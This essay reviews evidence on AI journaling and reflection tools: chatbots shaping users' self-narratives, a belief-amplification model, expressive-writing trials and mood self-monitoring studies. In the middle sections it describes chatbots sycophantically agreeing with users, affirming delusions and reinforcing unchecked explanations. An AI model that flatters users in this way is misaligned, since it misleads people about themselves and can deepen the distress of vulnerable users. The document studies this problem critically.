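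Early evidence for this was mostly indirect. For example, Harvey and colleagues (2023) found that Australian pupils who took a course in managing emotions reported slightly more depression and anxiety afterwards than pupils who had ordinary lessons. The course taught many things, so labels may not have been responsible. In a more direct experiment, Sandra and colleagues (2025) gave young adults without ADHD a workshop about the condition, and more of them came to think they had it. This supports the first step of the hypothesis, that information can change how people interpret their experiences, but it doesn't establish that they then become more impaired. A label can also help, by ending years of self-blame or getting someone to a doctor.

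An AI reflection tool could have a stronger effect than a campaign because it applies the label to a person's own life. People who see a poster listing the signs of depression must decide for themselves whether they have those signs, while a user of the tool can read in her weekly report that her last nine entries show them.

### Deferring to a chatbot, or steering it

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI* (2025), the philosopher Lucy Osler argues that people often work out their life stories in conversation. A listener asks about some details and ignores others, laughs or looks worried, and suggests what an event meant. Chatbots now take part in this. If Osler describes a difficult conversation at work and Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, calls her brave, she gains an interpretation she might not have reached alone. She sees value in this, especially for lonely people, but raises two opposing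 worries.

First, users may defer to the chatbot. Osler borrows the idea of narrative deference from the philosopher Eleanor Byrne, who applies it when one person takes authority over how an experience central to another's life story is told. For example, someone who lost memories through illness may depend on a relative's account of what they can't remember. A chatbot usually has no memories of the event, but Osler thinks people may still defer to its interpretation because they talk to it as if it were a person while trusting it as an impartial machine with vast knowledge. That trust could also lead them to accept stereotypes the model has learned from its training data.

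Blashki (2026), an Australian doctor, gives an everyday example in *When AI seems to know you better than you know yourself*. ChatGPT summarised his year, which included 909 conversations, and picked out three themes. He found the summary accurate but was bothered that he had accepted it without question.

C. Thi Nguyen, another philosopher whom Osler cites, explains this kind of acceptance by saying that people enjoy feeling that something has become clear and take that feeling as a sign that they can stop inquiring. But a system can produce the feeling without the understanding. For instance, a step count looks like a clear measure of health, though it leaves most of health out. "You withdraw when criticised" could have the same appeal, because it makes a confusing month look simple.

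A tool that reduces rumination may not improve self-understanding. A neat explanation might let people stop going over a question and feel better, while leaving them with a false story about themselves. In a study that measured only brooding, this would look like a success.

Osler's second worry is that users may have too much control. They choose what to disclose, can tell the chatbot how to behave, and can start again if they dislike a reply. Chatbots also tend to be sycophantic, so what looks like a second opinion can be the user's own opinion repeated back to her. Osler imagines a cruel person who comes to see themselves as self-sacrificing. She also discusses reported cases of chatbots affirming delusions.

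The two worries are compatible. Bem's condition suggests that people will tend to defer to the chatbot when they are unsure about themselves and steer it when they already have a firm view. Both can happen in one conversation. For example, a user might hint that her childhood explains her shyness, the chatbot might develop the hint into a fluent account, and she might then accept it as the chatbot's independent judgment. Researchers could test this by recording how sure people are about themselves before the conversation and whether they or the chatbot first suggest each explanation.

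### The belief-amplification model

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, describe how such an exchange could strengthen a belief over time. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share and reinforce the same delusion. In their model, the process runs as follows:

1. A user expresses a belief, such as a suspicion that colleagues left her out of lunch on purpose.
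2. The chatbot tends to agree, partly because its training rewarded replies that human raters liked, and people like agreement.
3. The user favours information that fits what she already believes, and treats the confident reply as outside confirmation.
4. She states the belief more strongly, and her message becomes part of the conversation that shapes the next reply.
5. The chatbot adapts to the stronger version, and the cycle repeats.

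Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations of ten turns each. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia. A second played the chatbot, with instructions that ranged from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions, and a third rated each message. More paranoid messages from either side tended to be followed by more paranoid replies. No people took part, so this is evidence about how one model adapts to its partner, not about how human beliefs change.

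Even if people do respond this way, mutual influence does not guarantee that a belief will keep growing. In a simplified version of the loop, let *u* be how far the user's belief is above its usual strength, and *c* how far the chatbot's replies are from neutral. In each round, the user keeps a share *r* of *u* and adds a share *p* of *c*. The chatbot keeps a share *s* of *c* and adds a share *q* of *u*. The new values are

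*u*′ = *ru* + *pc* and *c*′ = *sc* + *qu*.

When *r* and *s* are both below 1, the belief keeps growing only if *pq* is greater than (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*). Suppose *p* is 0.3 and *q* is 0.4, so *pq* is 0.12. If both sides keep 70% from one round to the next, (1 − *r*)(1 − *s*) is 0.09 and the belief grows. If they keep 60%, it is 0.16 and the belief returns to its usual strength. A friendly lunch with the same colleagues would lower *r*, while a tool that stores the suspicion and displays it again would raise *s*.

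Dohnány and colleagues expect the same process to affect the general population in subtler ways, though they call many aspects of their proposal speculative. People without psychiatric conditions also use agreeable chatbots and like having their views confirmed. But people with psychosis are more likely to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Most people's views of themselves also rest on years of memories and other people's reactions, which should make *p* smaller.

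Amplification probably also depends on what the belief is. A chatbot trained to please is unlikely to agree with "I am worthless", but it may well agree with "my manager is jealous of me". Ordinary users may therefore drift towards stories that flatter them or blame others. When users tell self-critical stories, the chatbot could soften their judgment of themselves but strengthen their explanation, for instance by replying that it makes sense to withdraw after growing up with a harsh father. The user would feel better and become surer of a cause that nobody has checked. In ordinary use, people seem more likely to grow certain of a plausible story in this way than to develop increasingly strange beliefs.

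### How a chatbot differs from a friend, a therapist or a diary

Other people also shape how we see ourselves. Osler says her sister would agree that Osler is a bossy older sister but might question it if she called herself quiet. Other relatives are less helpful and may keep bringing up someone's childhood mistakes until she struggles to see herself as an adult. A malicious partner may discourage any story in which she is capable. A chatbot could give such a person an alternative. Diaries shape self-narratives too, because they preserve some days and leave out others.

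Stored records can even correct a distorted story. The philosopher Anna Bortolan argues that digital memories can support a person's sense of who she is when depression makes it hard to reach. Osler gives the example of a mood tracker that shows someone that earlier depressive periods lifted after a few weeks. She adds that if someone has been depressed for years, an archive of sad entries might instead make it harder to form a happier story. The benefit depends on what the record contains, and a journal that someone writes in mostly on bad days will not provide it.

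AI tools do have some new, or at least unusual, features. One is that they can write in the user's voice. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), an AI system reworded people's negative thoughts in the first person. Many participants experienced the new versions as an extension of their own thinking, which made them easier to accept. When a therapist suggests a new thought, the client at least knows whose idea it was. The participants liked the results, and some said the AI helped them find words for unclear emotions, but a thought can make someone feel understood without being true.

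A chatbot's memory may make users slightly more accepting of its suggestions. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people talked to chatbots for five days. Those whose chatbot drew on summaries of earlier conversations seemed more willing to accept its plausible suggestions than those whose chatbot did not, by 0.17 standard deviations. Five days is too short to tell whether this small effect grows.

The most important difference between a chatbot and a human listener is that the chatbot usually has little evidence beyond what the user tells it. In *The Intercepted Self*, Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou (2025) point out that a human assistant has her own position and context, whereas an AI assistant exists only in relation to its user's. A friend may have been at the meeting the user describes, or seen how the user behaves at parties. Therapists also depend heavily on what clients tell them, but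 they can notice a long silence or a change of tone, and are trained in when to doubt an account.

A user should learn more from agreement when the other party judges independently of her. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that her manager treated her unfairly. If a friend would agree with her in 80% of cases when she is right and 30% when she is wrong, the friend's agreement should raise the chance to 73%. If a chatbot would agree in 95% of cases when she is right and 90% when she is wrong, its agreement should raise it only to 51%. She could test her own chatbot by turning memory off and describing the same meeting in two new chats, once from her side and once from her manager's. If the chatbot sides with the narrator both times, its agreement gives her no evidence about who was right.

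## What trials of expressive writing found

In expressive writing, people write about their deepest thoughts and feelings on a painful experience, usually for 15 to 20 minutes on each of several days, and nobody replies. Psychologists began testing this long before chatbots could respond to diary entries, and have now done so in hundreds of studies. The results give a baseline for AI reflection tools, whose questions and summaries are worth having only if users do better with them than by writing alone.

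### The original experiment

The method began with *Confronting a Traumatic Event*, in which Pennebaker and Beall (1986) asked 46 psychology students to write alone in a cubicle for 15 minutes on four evenings in a row. A control group described trivial things, such as their shoes or living room. The others wrote about upsetting experiences from their own lives. Some described only what had happened, some only how they felt, and some both. The students marked their essays with a number instead of a name and put them in a box.

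Students who wrote about both events and feelings felt worse at first. Their negative mood rose by an average of 3.8 points during a session, compared with 1.7 points for those who wrote only about feelings and 0.6 for those who wrote only about events. In the control group it fell by 1.0. Over the next six months, the students who had written about both made fewer visits to the campus health centre. Only 11 students were in this group, so a few colds could have changed the result, and Pennebaker and Beall called their findings preliminary.

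A decade later, *Writing About Emotional Experiences as a Therapeutic Process* (Pennebaker, 1997) set out what had become the standard instructions. Writers should "really let go", ignore spelling and grammar, and keep writing until the time is up. They may connect the topic to their relationships, their past, or who they would like to be. Many people cried or became upset, but the overwhelming majority called the writing valuable. Early trials also reported that students got better grades and that professionals who had lost their jobs found new ones sooner.

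Pennebaker and Beall suspected that hiding a painful experience strains the body and that writing about it relieves the strain. Later experiments gave this idea little support. *Emotional and physical health benefits of expressive writing* (Baikie and Wilhelm, 2005) reports that people gained as much from writing about traumas they had already told others about as from writing about ones they had kept secret. In another experiment, people's physical health improved after they wrote about traumas they had only imagined, so better health after writing does not show that people have understood their own lives.

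### How large the benefit is

Researchers have pooled these trials several times, with different results. Smyth's *Written Emotional Expression* (1998) found a substantial benefit in a small set of early studies. Frattaroli's much larger review (2006) found a small one. Two later meta-analyses focused on mental health: Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling's *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms* (2018) and Guo's *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* (2023). The table gives the benefit in standard deviations so trials with different questionnaires can be compared.

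| Review | Trials | People and outcomes | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smyth | 13 | Healthy people; physical health, mental health and daily functioning | 0.47 |
| Frattaroli | 146 | Healthy and ill people; a wide range of outcomes | 0.15 |
| Reinhold and colleagues | 39 | Physically healthy adults without post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD); depression | 0.09 straight after writing, 0.03 about six months later |
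| Guo | 31 | Healthy people and people with mild symptoms; depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12, appearing after a delay |

Guo's figure of 0.12 means the average writer would end up less distressed than about 55% of the comparison group, instead of the 50% expected if writing did nothing. In a large student trial, where scores on a ten-question depression scale had a standard deviation of about 6 points, a benefit of that size would be about 0.7 points.

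The reviews disagree partly because they counted different outcomes. Smyth and Frattaroli both counted physical health as well as mood, and the evidence for physical health was more consistent, at least in the early years. Reinhold and colleagues counted only depression, and left out trials that had selected people for trauma or physical illness. But Frattaroli also found a benefit of about 0.15 standard deviations for depression alone, so the choice of outcome can't fully explain the disagreement. Two other reviews from the same period, covering 61 and 30 studies, found no benefit for either physical or mental health.

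Chance may account for some of the gap between the two recent meta-analyses, because their 95% confidence intervals overlap. Reinhold and colleagues' interval at the first follow-up runs from a benefit of 0.16 standard deviations to a harm of 0.09, and Guo's runs from a benefit of 0.04 to one of 0.21. However, Reinhold and colleagues included one trial with an unusually large benefit of 2.1 standard deviations. Without that trial, the average benefit disappears and the interval narrows to between a benefit of 0.03 and a harm of 0.06, which no longer overlaps with Guo's.

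They also disagree about timing. Reinhold and colleagues found a very small benefit straight after the last session and none later, whereas Guo found a benefit only later. The early benefit is doubtful, because only about a third of the comparisons measured depression at that point. A single trial can be just as hard to interpret. In *The durability of beneficial health effects associated with expressive writing* (2009), students who did expressive writing were less depressed than the control group after two months, but not after four or six.

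More recent work has not resolved the dispute. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals*, a 2026 review of seven studies, found fairly consistent improvements in depression and trauma symptoms but less effect on anxiety. But seven studies of one profession cannot outweigh the larger reviews. For a healthy adult, a few sessions of expressive writing probably improve mood slightly or not at all.

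### Who benefits and who gets worse

A small average effect can result from larger effects in opposite directions. If 30% of writers improved by 0.4 standard deviations, 30% got worse by 0.3 and the rest stayed the same, the average benefit would be 0.03, the same average that Reinhold and colleagues found at follow-up. Researchers have therefore looked for moderators, traits or conditions that change the size or direction of the effect.

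Age and sex have not reliably predicted who benefits from expressive writing. In *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023) note that Smyth found larger psychological benefits in samples with more men, Reinhold and colleagues found larger benefits in samples with more women, and Frattaroli found no difference. Reinhold and colleagues also found that older samples benefited more, but the other two reviews did not.

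In some trials, expressive writing helped people who brood, or habitually dwell on what is wrong, even though the rumination experiments suggest that they should suffer most when asked to explore their worst experiences. Eva-Maria Gortner and colleagues (2006) recruited students who had been depressed in the past but had few symptoms at the time, and had them write for 20 minutes a day on three consecutive days. Six months later, among students who tended to suppress their emotions, the expressive writing group was less depressed than the control group. A fall in brooding statistically accounted for the benefit, as Yang and Li (2020) also note in *Training Positive Rumination in Expressive Writing to Enhance Psychological Adjustment*. In 2008, Denise Sloan and colleagues found that high brooders were less depressed after expressive writing than low brooders were, while a tendency towards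 reflection made no difference.

*Maladaptive rumination moderates the effects of written emotional disclosure* (O'Connor, Ashley and colleagues, 2014), a study of blood pressure, partly fits this pattern. It analysed 52 young women who had written for 20 minutes on three days, either about their most stressful experiences or about their daily activities. Two weeks later, the women wore monitors that took their blood pressure every half hour for 12 hours. Among women who brooded little, diastolic pressure (the lower of the two figures) was about 5 points higher after expressive writing than after neutral writing. Among those who brooded a lot, it was about 3 points lower, but that difference could be due to chance. By 14 weeks, neither writing nor brooding made a measurable difference.

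O'Connor and colleagues suggest that women who brooded little may have reacted more strongly because they were less used to revisiting painful memories. Average readings stayed well within the normal range, so the increase was not dangerous. The study only weakly supports the idea that writing helps brooders, because expressive and neutral writing had clearly different effects only among women who brooded little.

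The most worrying result comes from David Sbarra and colleagues (2013), who studied 90 adults soon after a marital separation. Participants did standard expressive writing, a version that asked for a coherent story of the separation, or neutral writing. Up to nine months later, those who had been actively searching for meaning in the separation were worse off emotionally if they had done either kind of expressive writing than if they had done neutral writing. This conflicts with the hope, raised by Gortner's and Sloan's results, that writing helps people get past problems they are stuck on.

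The findings might conflict because Gortner's students were not in the middle of a depressive episode, while Sbarra's participants were still living through a separation. A trial from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic also suggests a risk in writing about stress that is still going on. Vukčević Marković, Bjekić and Priebe (2020), in *Effectiveness of Expressive Writing in the Reduction of Psychological Distress*, randomly assigned 120 Serbian speakers to their usual sources of support or to five 20-minute sessions of writing about life in the pandemic. Average stress scores rose from 10.2 to 11.6 among the writers and fell from 8.3 to 7.2 in the comparison group. A month later, the groups no longer differed once the researchers adjusted for starting scores.

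This is only moderate evidence of harm, because the writers were already more stressed when the trial began. The job-loss trial also counts against the explanation based on timing, since those professionals still needed work when they wrote and seem to have benefited. To find out whether timing matters, researchers would need to assign some people to write during a crisis and others to write months later.

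For trauma, the results depend heavily on the support people receive. Baikie and Wilhelm cite trials in which expressive writing made things worse for adult survivors of childhood abuse and for eight Vietnam veterans with PTSD. But Reinhold and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of nine studies in which trained therapists ran writing treatments for PTSD, and the average benefit was large, at 0.81 standard deviations. Those treatments included more than writing, so the benefit may not have come from feedback alone. It is therefore risky to assume that software can offer the same exercise without the therapist.

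### Changing the instructions

An AI tool's prompt is also an instruction, and small changes to it might matter. Rude and colleagues tested a change to the writing instructions with 833 students, who wrote online for 15 minutes on each of three days. One group received the standard instructions, and another described how they used their time. A third group received the standard instructions after a message telling them that painful emotions are common and temporary. The message encouraged them to be curious about their feelings and as kind to themselves as they would be to a close friend.

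Two weeks later, the three groups did not differ significantly in depression. Rude and colleagues then looked at essay length, which they took as a sign of how deeply people had engaged. Among the roughly 29% who wrote more than about 1,725 words in total, students who had received the acceptance message were less depressed than either of the other groups. The standard instructions did no better than neutral writing at any length.

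This result justifies another trial, but not yet a new prompt. The researchers assigned the instructions at random, but the students decided how much to write, so those who wrote a lot in one group may have differed from those who did in another. Length was also only weakly related to other signs of engagement, such as how closely students said they had followed the instructions. In an earlier trial, a similar message worked better than neutral writing, but its advantage over standard expressive writing could have been chance. If acceptance does help, it may be because it discourages people from treating a bad feeling as a personal failing, as people typically do when they brood.

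Other researchers ask writers to look for something good. Yang and Li selected students who often thought about events in negative ways and rarely in positive ones. Ten attended a half-hour session each week for five weeks, and nine formed a waiting group. In two sessions, the students wrote about an upsetting experience and its positive effects, such as strengths they had discovered. In two others, they relived their happiest times, and in the last they chose either kind of event. They had daily homework, and from the second week the experimenter commented on their writing. Depression and negative rumination fell among those who attended the sessions, and their life satisfaction rose. The waiting group did not change significantly.

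The training included feedback, so it resembles an AI reflection tool more closely than the classic method does. But the trial was very small, and its design cannot separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of attention from a counsellor in training. One of its measures also overlapped closely with the homework. Students practised thoughts such as "I have a bright future", then reported how often they had these thoughts in a questionnaire on positive rumination.

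In a larger set of studies, people wrote about topics such as gratitude or their best possible future. *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations* (Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 51 of these studies and found fairly consistent benefits for well-being, but rated the quality of every study as poor or fair. *The Effects of Expressive Writing and Benefit-Focused Writing* (Robertson, 2025) found that writing about the benefits of an experience reduced students' anxiety and depression, while standard expressive writing reduced only anxiety.

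Positive prompts are therefore a reasonable option for people who want to feel better. But like MindScape's goal-setting prompts, they influence what people write, so an AI tool may later tell a user that she grows through adversity when that idea came from the prompt.

### "Because" and "I realise"

The best-known explanation for why expressive writing helps is that it lets people turn a confused experience into a coherent story. Pennebaker and his colleagues built a program that counts words by category, including causal words such as "because" and insight words such as "realize". In six studies, people whose physical health improved tended to use more of both kinds over the days of writing. They also used more positive emotion words and a moderate number of negative ones. Judges who read the essays saw them progress from poorly organised descriptions on the first day to coherent stories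 on the last.

Some experiments support the idea that language matters. In one that Pennebaker describes, one group of students expressed a traumatic experience through bodily movement, and another did the same and then wrote. Both groups said they felt happier in the following months, but only the group that also wrote improved in physical health and grades. *Changes in language use mediate expressive writing's benefits* links changes in wording to better quality of life after a heart attack. Baikie and Wilhelm also cite evidence that people need to form a narrative to benefit.

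But the word counts cannot show that finding an explanation makes people healthier. Recovery may come first and make it easier to write a clear account. A program that counts "because" also treats "I was upset because the meeting ran late" and "I was upset because I always fail" alike, though the second sentence is closer to brooding. Stapleton, Zhang and Berman (2021), in *The Event-Specific Benefits of Writing About a Difficult Life Experience*, note that cognitive processing is among the explanations with the least support in Frattaroli's review. Writing a coherent story also did not protect Sbarra's participants from harm.

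Wilson's experiments suggest that a plausible reason for a feeling can be wrong. A developer who rewarded an AI model for getting users to write "because" and "I realise" would get more explanations, but not necessarily better ones.

### What carries over to AI tools

The temporary drop in mood probably carries over to AI tools, at least when people write about painful events. If users rate their mood straight after such an entry, the rating will often reflect a low point that the writing caused. A mood chart that includes those ratings will make their days look worse than they were. It would be better to collect ratings before the entry or later that day.

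Users' opinions are also a poor guide to whether a tool works. In the pandemic trial, two-thirds of the writers who were asked at the end said they had benefited, although their stress had risen during the sessions and they ended up no better off than the comparison group. They may have valued something the questionnaires missed, such as feeling less alone with their thoughts, but a company that reported only their answers would have made the trial look like a success.

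The benefit may also be limited to the event people write about. Stapleton and colleagues had students write for 20 minutes about one of two difficult events in their lives. Afterwards, they felt stronger and less upset about that event than about the other one, and did less to avoid thinking about it, but they had no fewer intrusive thoughts about it. If this holds for AI tools, which old problem a tool raises will affect which one the user gets help with.

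The classic method also involves much less writing than daily use of an AI tool. In the trials that Reinhold and colleagues pooled, participants wrote for an average of 3.8 sessions of 17.5 minutes, or a little over an hour in total. Someone who journals for ten minutes a day will pass that within a week. Reinhold and colleagues found that each extra session was associated with an additional benefit of 0.03 standard deviations. That rate cannot hold for long, because a hundred sessions would then produce a benefit of 3 standard deviations, far more than psychotherapy achieves. The trials do not show when the benefit levels off, or whether months of writing about the same problem turn into rumination.

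Participants in the classic trials also got no reply to what they wrote. They usually handed in their essays and did not see them again, and people in the pandemic trial were told not to reread their writing. In a 1987 experiment that Pennebaker describes, some students wrote on paper for the experimenter to collect, and others wrote on a children's "magic pad", where the words vanish when the writer lifts the plastic sheet. The two groups did not differ in their bodily reactions or in what they reported. This suggests that people's reactions to expressive writing don't depend on having a reader, but the experiment didn't test what happens when a reader replies.

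Baikie and Wilhelm advise clinicians to give no feedback and to let patients keep their writing private. Yet Wilhelm, a psychiatrist, also describes offering patients an analysis of how their language had changed. This was an early, human version of an AI journal's report, but patients received it only if they asked and after they had finished writing, so it could not influence the entries it described.

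An AI tool can supply the story before the user has worked one out. This may help someone who is stuck, or it may take away the part of the exercise that helps, if Pennebaker is right that people benefit from moving from confusion to coherence themselves. Researchers could test this by having some users write their own summary before seeing the tool's, and showing others the tool's summary straight away. Because the benefit of writing is small, a trial would need about 1,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations.

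## What happens when people monitor their own moods and symptoms

AI journals often ask users to rate their mood as well as write about it, and then chart the ratings. Psychologists call regularly recording one's own mood, symptoms or behaviour "self-monitoring". Recording something can change it, an effect they call "reactivity". If rating their mood every evening made it worse, a tool could harm users before giving them any feedback.

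### From counting cigarettes to rating moods

Behaviour therapists noticed reactivity in the 1960s and 1970s, when they asked clients to count cigarettes, snacks or arguments before treatment to get a baseline. The counts often started to change straight away, usually in the direction the client valued. In 1974, Alan Kazdin tested this by having students make up sentences and count how often they used certain words. They used the words more if he had described them as desirable and less if undesirable.

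Psychologists disagreed about why recording a behaviour changes it. Frederick Kanfer thought that people compare the record with their own standards, then reward or criticise themselves. Rosemery Nelson and Steven Hayes argued in 1981 that the whole procedure, including the notebook and the therapist's instructions, reminds people of the consequences of what they do. This would explain why people often changed even when they counted inaccurately. In a 1999 review, William Korotitsch and Rosemery Nelson-Gray listed conditions that affect how much people change, such as whether they want to change, have a goal and get feedback. Users of an AI journal often meet all three conditions, so the older theory suggests that tracking their mood should improve it.

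But moods differ from habits in ways that could weaken or even reverse the effect. A smoker who notices a tenth mark on the card can leave the next cigarette in the packet, but people can't choose not to feel sad. Self-criticism may help the smoker stop, but it is likely to make a sad person sadder. A low rating also reminds people that they feel worse than they would like, which on Watkins's account can keep them ruminating, and it doesn't show them how to feel better. People might therefore benefit more from recording things they can control that affect their mood, such as walks or calls to friends, than from recording the mood itself.

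### What happens to students in a week

Researchers who use experience sampling, which asks people several times a day how they feel, need to know whether their questions change the answers. De Vuyst, Dejonckheere and colleagues (2019), in *Does repeatedly reporting positive or negative emotions in daily life*, gave 90 students phones that prompted them ten times a day for a week. At each prompt, a third of the students rated ten pleasant states, such as "cheerful", and another third rated ten unpleasant ones, such as "hopeless". The rest rated ten mostly physical states, such as thirst and itching. The students answered 92% of the prompts on average, or more than 600 ratings each.

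Average ratings stayed flat in all three groups. Depression scores fell by the end of the week and returned to their starting level a month later, but the pattern was similar among students who had rated thirst and itching. Reporting emotions therefore probably didn't cause the drop. Taking part in a study may have caused it, or rating physical states may have made students think about their emotions too, since hunger, for example, can come with irritation.

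The experiment could easily have missed a small effect. A simple comparison of two groups of 30 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.7 standard deviations. All of the students answered prompts, so the experiment could not show what would have happened without prompts. Students who rated only unpleasant states might also have become less cheerful without the researchers noticing.

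Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024), in *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, instead varied the number of prompts, asking 313 students to report their mood either three or nine times a day for a week. Three times a day, the students also rated how easy it had been to judge their mood and how certain they were of the rating, which served as a measure of emotional clarity. Clarity rose by about 0.28 points on a seven-point scale over the week, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how fast it rose. Average mood did not change in either group.

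Monitoring may have made people clearer about their feelings, but people also find almost any questionnaire easier with practice, and this experiment had no unmonitored group either. People can also feel clear about their moods and be wrong. Someone who has learned to label every bad evening "anxious" would find the rating easy and feel certain of it, even if she was mostly tired.

Ottenstein and colleagues expected the extra attention to help students who are good at repairing a bad mood and harm those who are not, but they found no such difference. They estimated that mood was improving in 53% of the students and worsening in 47%. Moods also change without monitoring, so this split does not show that monitoring helped some students and harmed others.

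The earlier research they summarise mostly found no change in positive or negative feelings. Two experiments varied the number of prompts; one found no effect on rumination, and the other found none on pain. The pain result is some evidence against the worry that tracking a symptom makes people feel it more. However, some studies found that teenagers' reports of suicidal thoughts or behaviour rose during monitoring, as did reports of alcohol use and prescription drug misuse. Those increases conflict with the older theory, since few people want to drink more or misuse drugs, but participants may just have become more honest.

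The right number of prompts may depend on the person. In a two-week study by Tamlin Conner and Katie Reid, people low in depression or neuroticism became happier when they received frequent prompts, while people high in either became happier when they received few. This suggests that a tool should prompt the second group about their mood less often. But when De Vuyst and colleagues looked for a similar pattern in students, their starting level of depression made no difference.

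### Emotional awareness and longer monitoring

A week may be too short for monitoring to help. The review *Prevention and early intervention of depression in young people* (Beames, Kikas and Werner-Seidler, 2021) describes a randomised trial of a monitoring app in 114 people aged 14 to 24 with mild or moderate mental health problems. The app made users more aware of their emotions but did not directly reduce depression. A second analysis of the trial found that monitoring was linked to lower depression indirectly, through greater emotional awareness.

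This fits the hope that people who understand their feelings can manage them better. But the researchers only controlled who used the app, not how aware people became of their emotions, so feeling better could also have made those emotions easier to understand. Ottenstein and colleagues found some support for this second explanation in students, who were clearer about their mood at moments when it was more pleasant.

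A better test of whether monitoring affects depression would follow people with symptoms for months and include a group that did not monitor. *Reactivity to smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment of depressive symptoms (MoodMonitor)* (van Ballegooijen, Ruwaard and colleagues, 2016) is a protocol for such a trial. It describes a plan to assign 160 adults with mild to moderate depressive symptoms to one of three groups for 12 weeks. The first group would rate their mood each day and the second their energy, and both could see their ratings on a graph. The third would make no daily ratings. All three groups would complete a depression questionnaire at the start, after six weeks and at the end.

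A protocol is only a plan, so it provides no evidence about whether monitoring is safe. The planned trial was also probably too small to detect the difference it aimed for, 0.25 standard deviations. Even after adjusting for people's starting scores, a comparison at one follow-up would need roughly 145 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. The trial was planned with about 53 per group, and some of them would drop out. Using both follow-ups would reduce the number needed, but probably not by enough.

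### Daily monitoring in bipolar disorder

People with bipolar disorder have episodes of depression and of mania, in which their mood and energy rise far above normal. Clinicians often encourage them to chart their mood so they can catch a new episode early. *Daily electronic self-monitoring in bipolar disorder using smartphones* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2015) reports on MONARCA I, a trial that randomly assigned 78 patients either to monitor themselves every day for six months or to use a phone only for ordinary purposes. Clinicians received the monitoring data and could respond to it. The researchers who rated patients' symptoms did not know which group each patient was in.

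Monitoring had no significant effect on depression or mania in the trial's main results, although people sometimes cite the trial as a reason for concern about mood tracking. Depression scores on the 17-item Hamilton scale were 2.0 points higher in the monitoring group, but this difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −0.1 to 4.2). Monitoring was associated with significantly more depressive symptoms, along with fewer manic ones, only in some subgroups.

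In a thesis on this research, Faurholt-Jepsen (2018) suggests that confronting symptoms every day may sustain depression by making patients interpret things more negatively and fear that they will not recover. She adds that MONARCA I tested a whole system, so it cannot separate the effect of recording symptoms from that of contact with clinicians. None of the seven earlier randomised trials she reviewed on electronic mood monitoring in bipolar disorder isolated the effect of recording symptoms.

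MONARCA II tested a new version of the system with 129 patients over nine months. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring on illness activity in bipolar disorder* (Faurholt-Jepsen, Frost and colleagues, 2019) again found no significant effect on depression or mania. The difference in depression was smaller this time, at 0.6 points (−0.8 to 2.0). In an average of the two trials that gives more weight to the more precise one, monitored patients scored 1.0 point higher (−0.1 to 2.2). The evidence therefore weakly suggests harm but is also compatible with no effect.

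In secondary analyses of MONARCA II, monitored patients had a higher risk of depressive episodes and a lower risk of manic ones, the same pattern as in the first trial's subgroups. Yet they also reported better quality of life and less stress. One possible explanation is that monitoring made them better at noticing and describing depressive symptoms, which would raise their depression scores even if they felt no worse. This could happen even if the researchers didn't know which patients were monitoring, because a depression interview relies on what patients say. But the patients themselves knew, so their reports of lower stress could partly reflect what they expected from monitoring.

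The same team addressed the possible harm in the protocol for its later trials, *Reducing the rate and duration of Re-ADMISsions among patients with unipolar disorder*, which calls for more attention to depressive symptoms and ways of reducing rumination. According to *Scoping review on the identification and evaluation of available digital applications*, another trial is comparing the monitoring system with and without feedback to clinicians. If patients do worse without that feedback, this would be a reason for concern about apps that collect symptoms but have no clinician to respond.

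### When patients see their own patterns

Two trials went beyond monitoring by showing depressed patients patterns in their own records. They are the closest test of pattern summaries from before AI tools could write them. *A therapeutic application of the experience sampling method* (Kramer, Simons and colleagues, 2014) focused on when patients felt good. For example, a psychologist or psychiatrist might show a patient which activities or company went with her better moods.

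Bastiaansen, Ornée and colleagues (2020) tested two versions of pattern feedback in the ZELF-i trial, reported in *An evaluation of the efficacy of two add-on ecological momentary intervention modules*. One covered activities and pleasant feelings, and the other unpleasant feelings and negative thinking, including brooding and worry. Patients who had answered more than 75% of the prompts also learned how things such as rumination and bad moods were related over time.

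| | Kramer and colleagues | Bastiaansen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 102 outpatients taking medication for depression, few of them in psychotherapy | 161 outpatients starting treatment for depression, nearly all of whom received psychotherapy |
| Monitoring | Ten prompts a day, three days a week, for six weeks | Five prompts a day for 28 days |
| Feedback | Weekly sessions with a psychologist or psychiatrist | Weekly reports by email and one final session with a research assistant |
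| Comparison groups | Monitoring with weekly meetings but no feedback; usual treatment | Usual treatment |
| Effect on depression over six months | 5.5 points better than usual treatment; 3.6 points better than monitoring without feedback, which could be chance | No significant difference |

The most useful comparison in the first trial is with monitoring alone, because both groups recorded their moods and met a researcher every week. The 3.6-point advantage on the Hamilton scale would matter to patients, but it narrowly missed statistical significance. It is also unclear how feedback helped, if it did. *Experience Sampling-Based Personalized Feedback and Positive Affect* (Hartmann, Wichers and colleagues, 2015) analysed the daily ratings from the same trial. Positive mood rose by only 0.3 points on a seven-point scale with feedback, compared with 0.1 with monitoring alone and 0.2 with usual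 treatment, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The feedback may have taken longer to work, or the benefit may have come from talking to a professional about one's week.

Monitoring without feedback did not seem to harm these patients. Their negative mood fell more than it did in patients who had only the usual treatment. Their depression also eased at first, but according to *Current State and Future Directions of Technology-Based Ecological Momentary Assessment and Intervention*, this improvement did not last.

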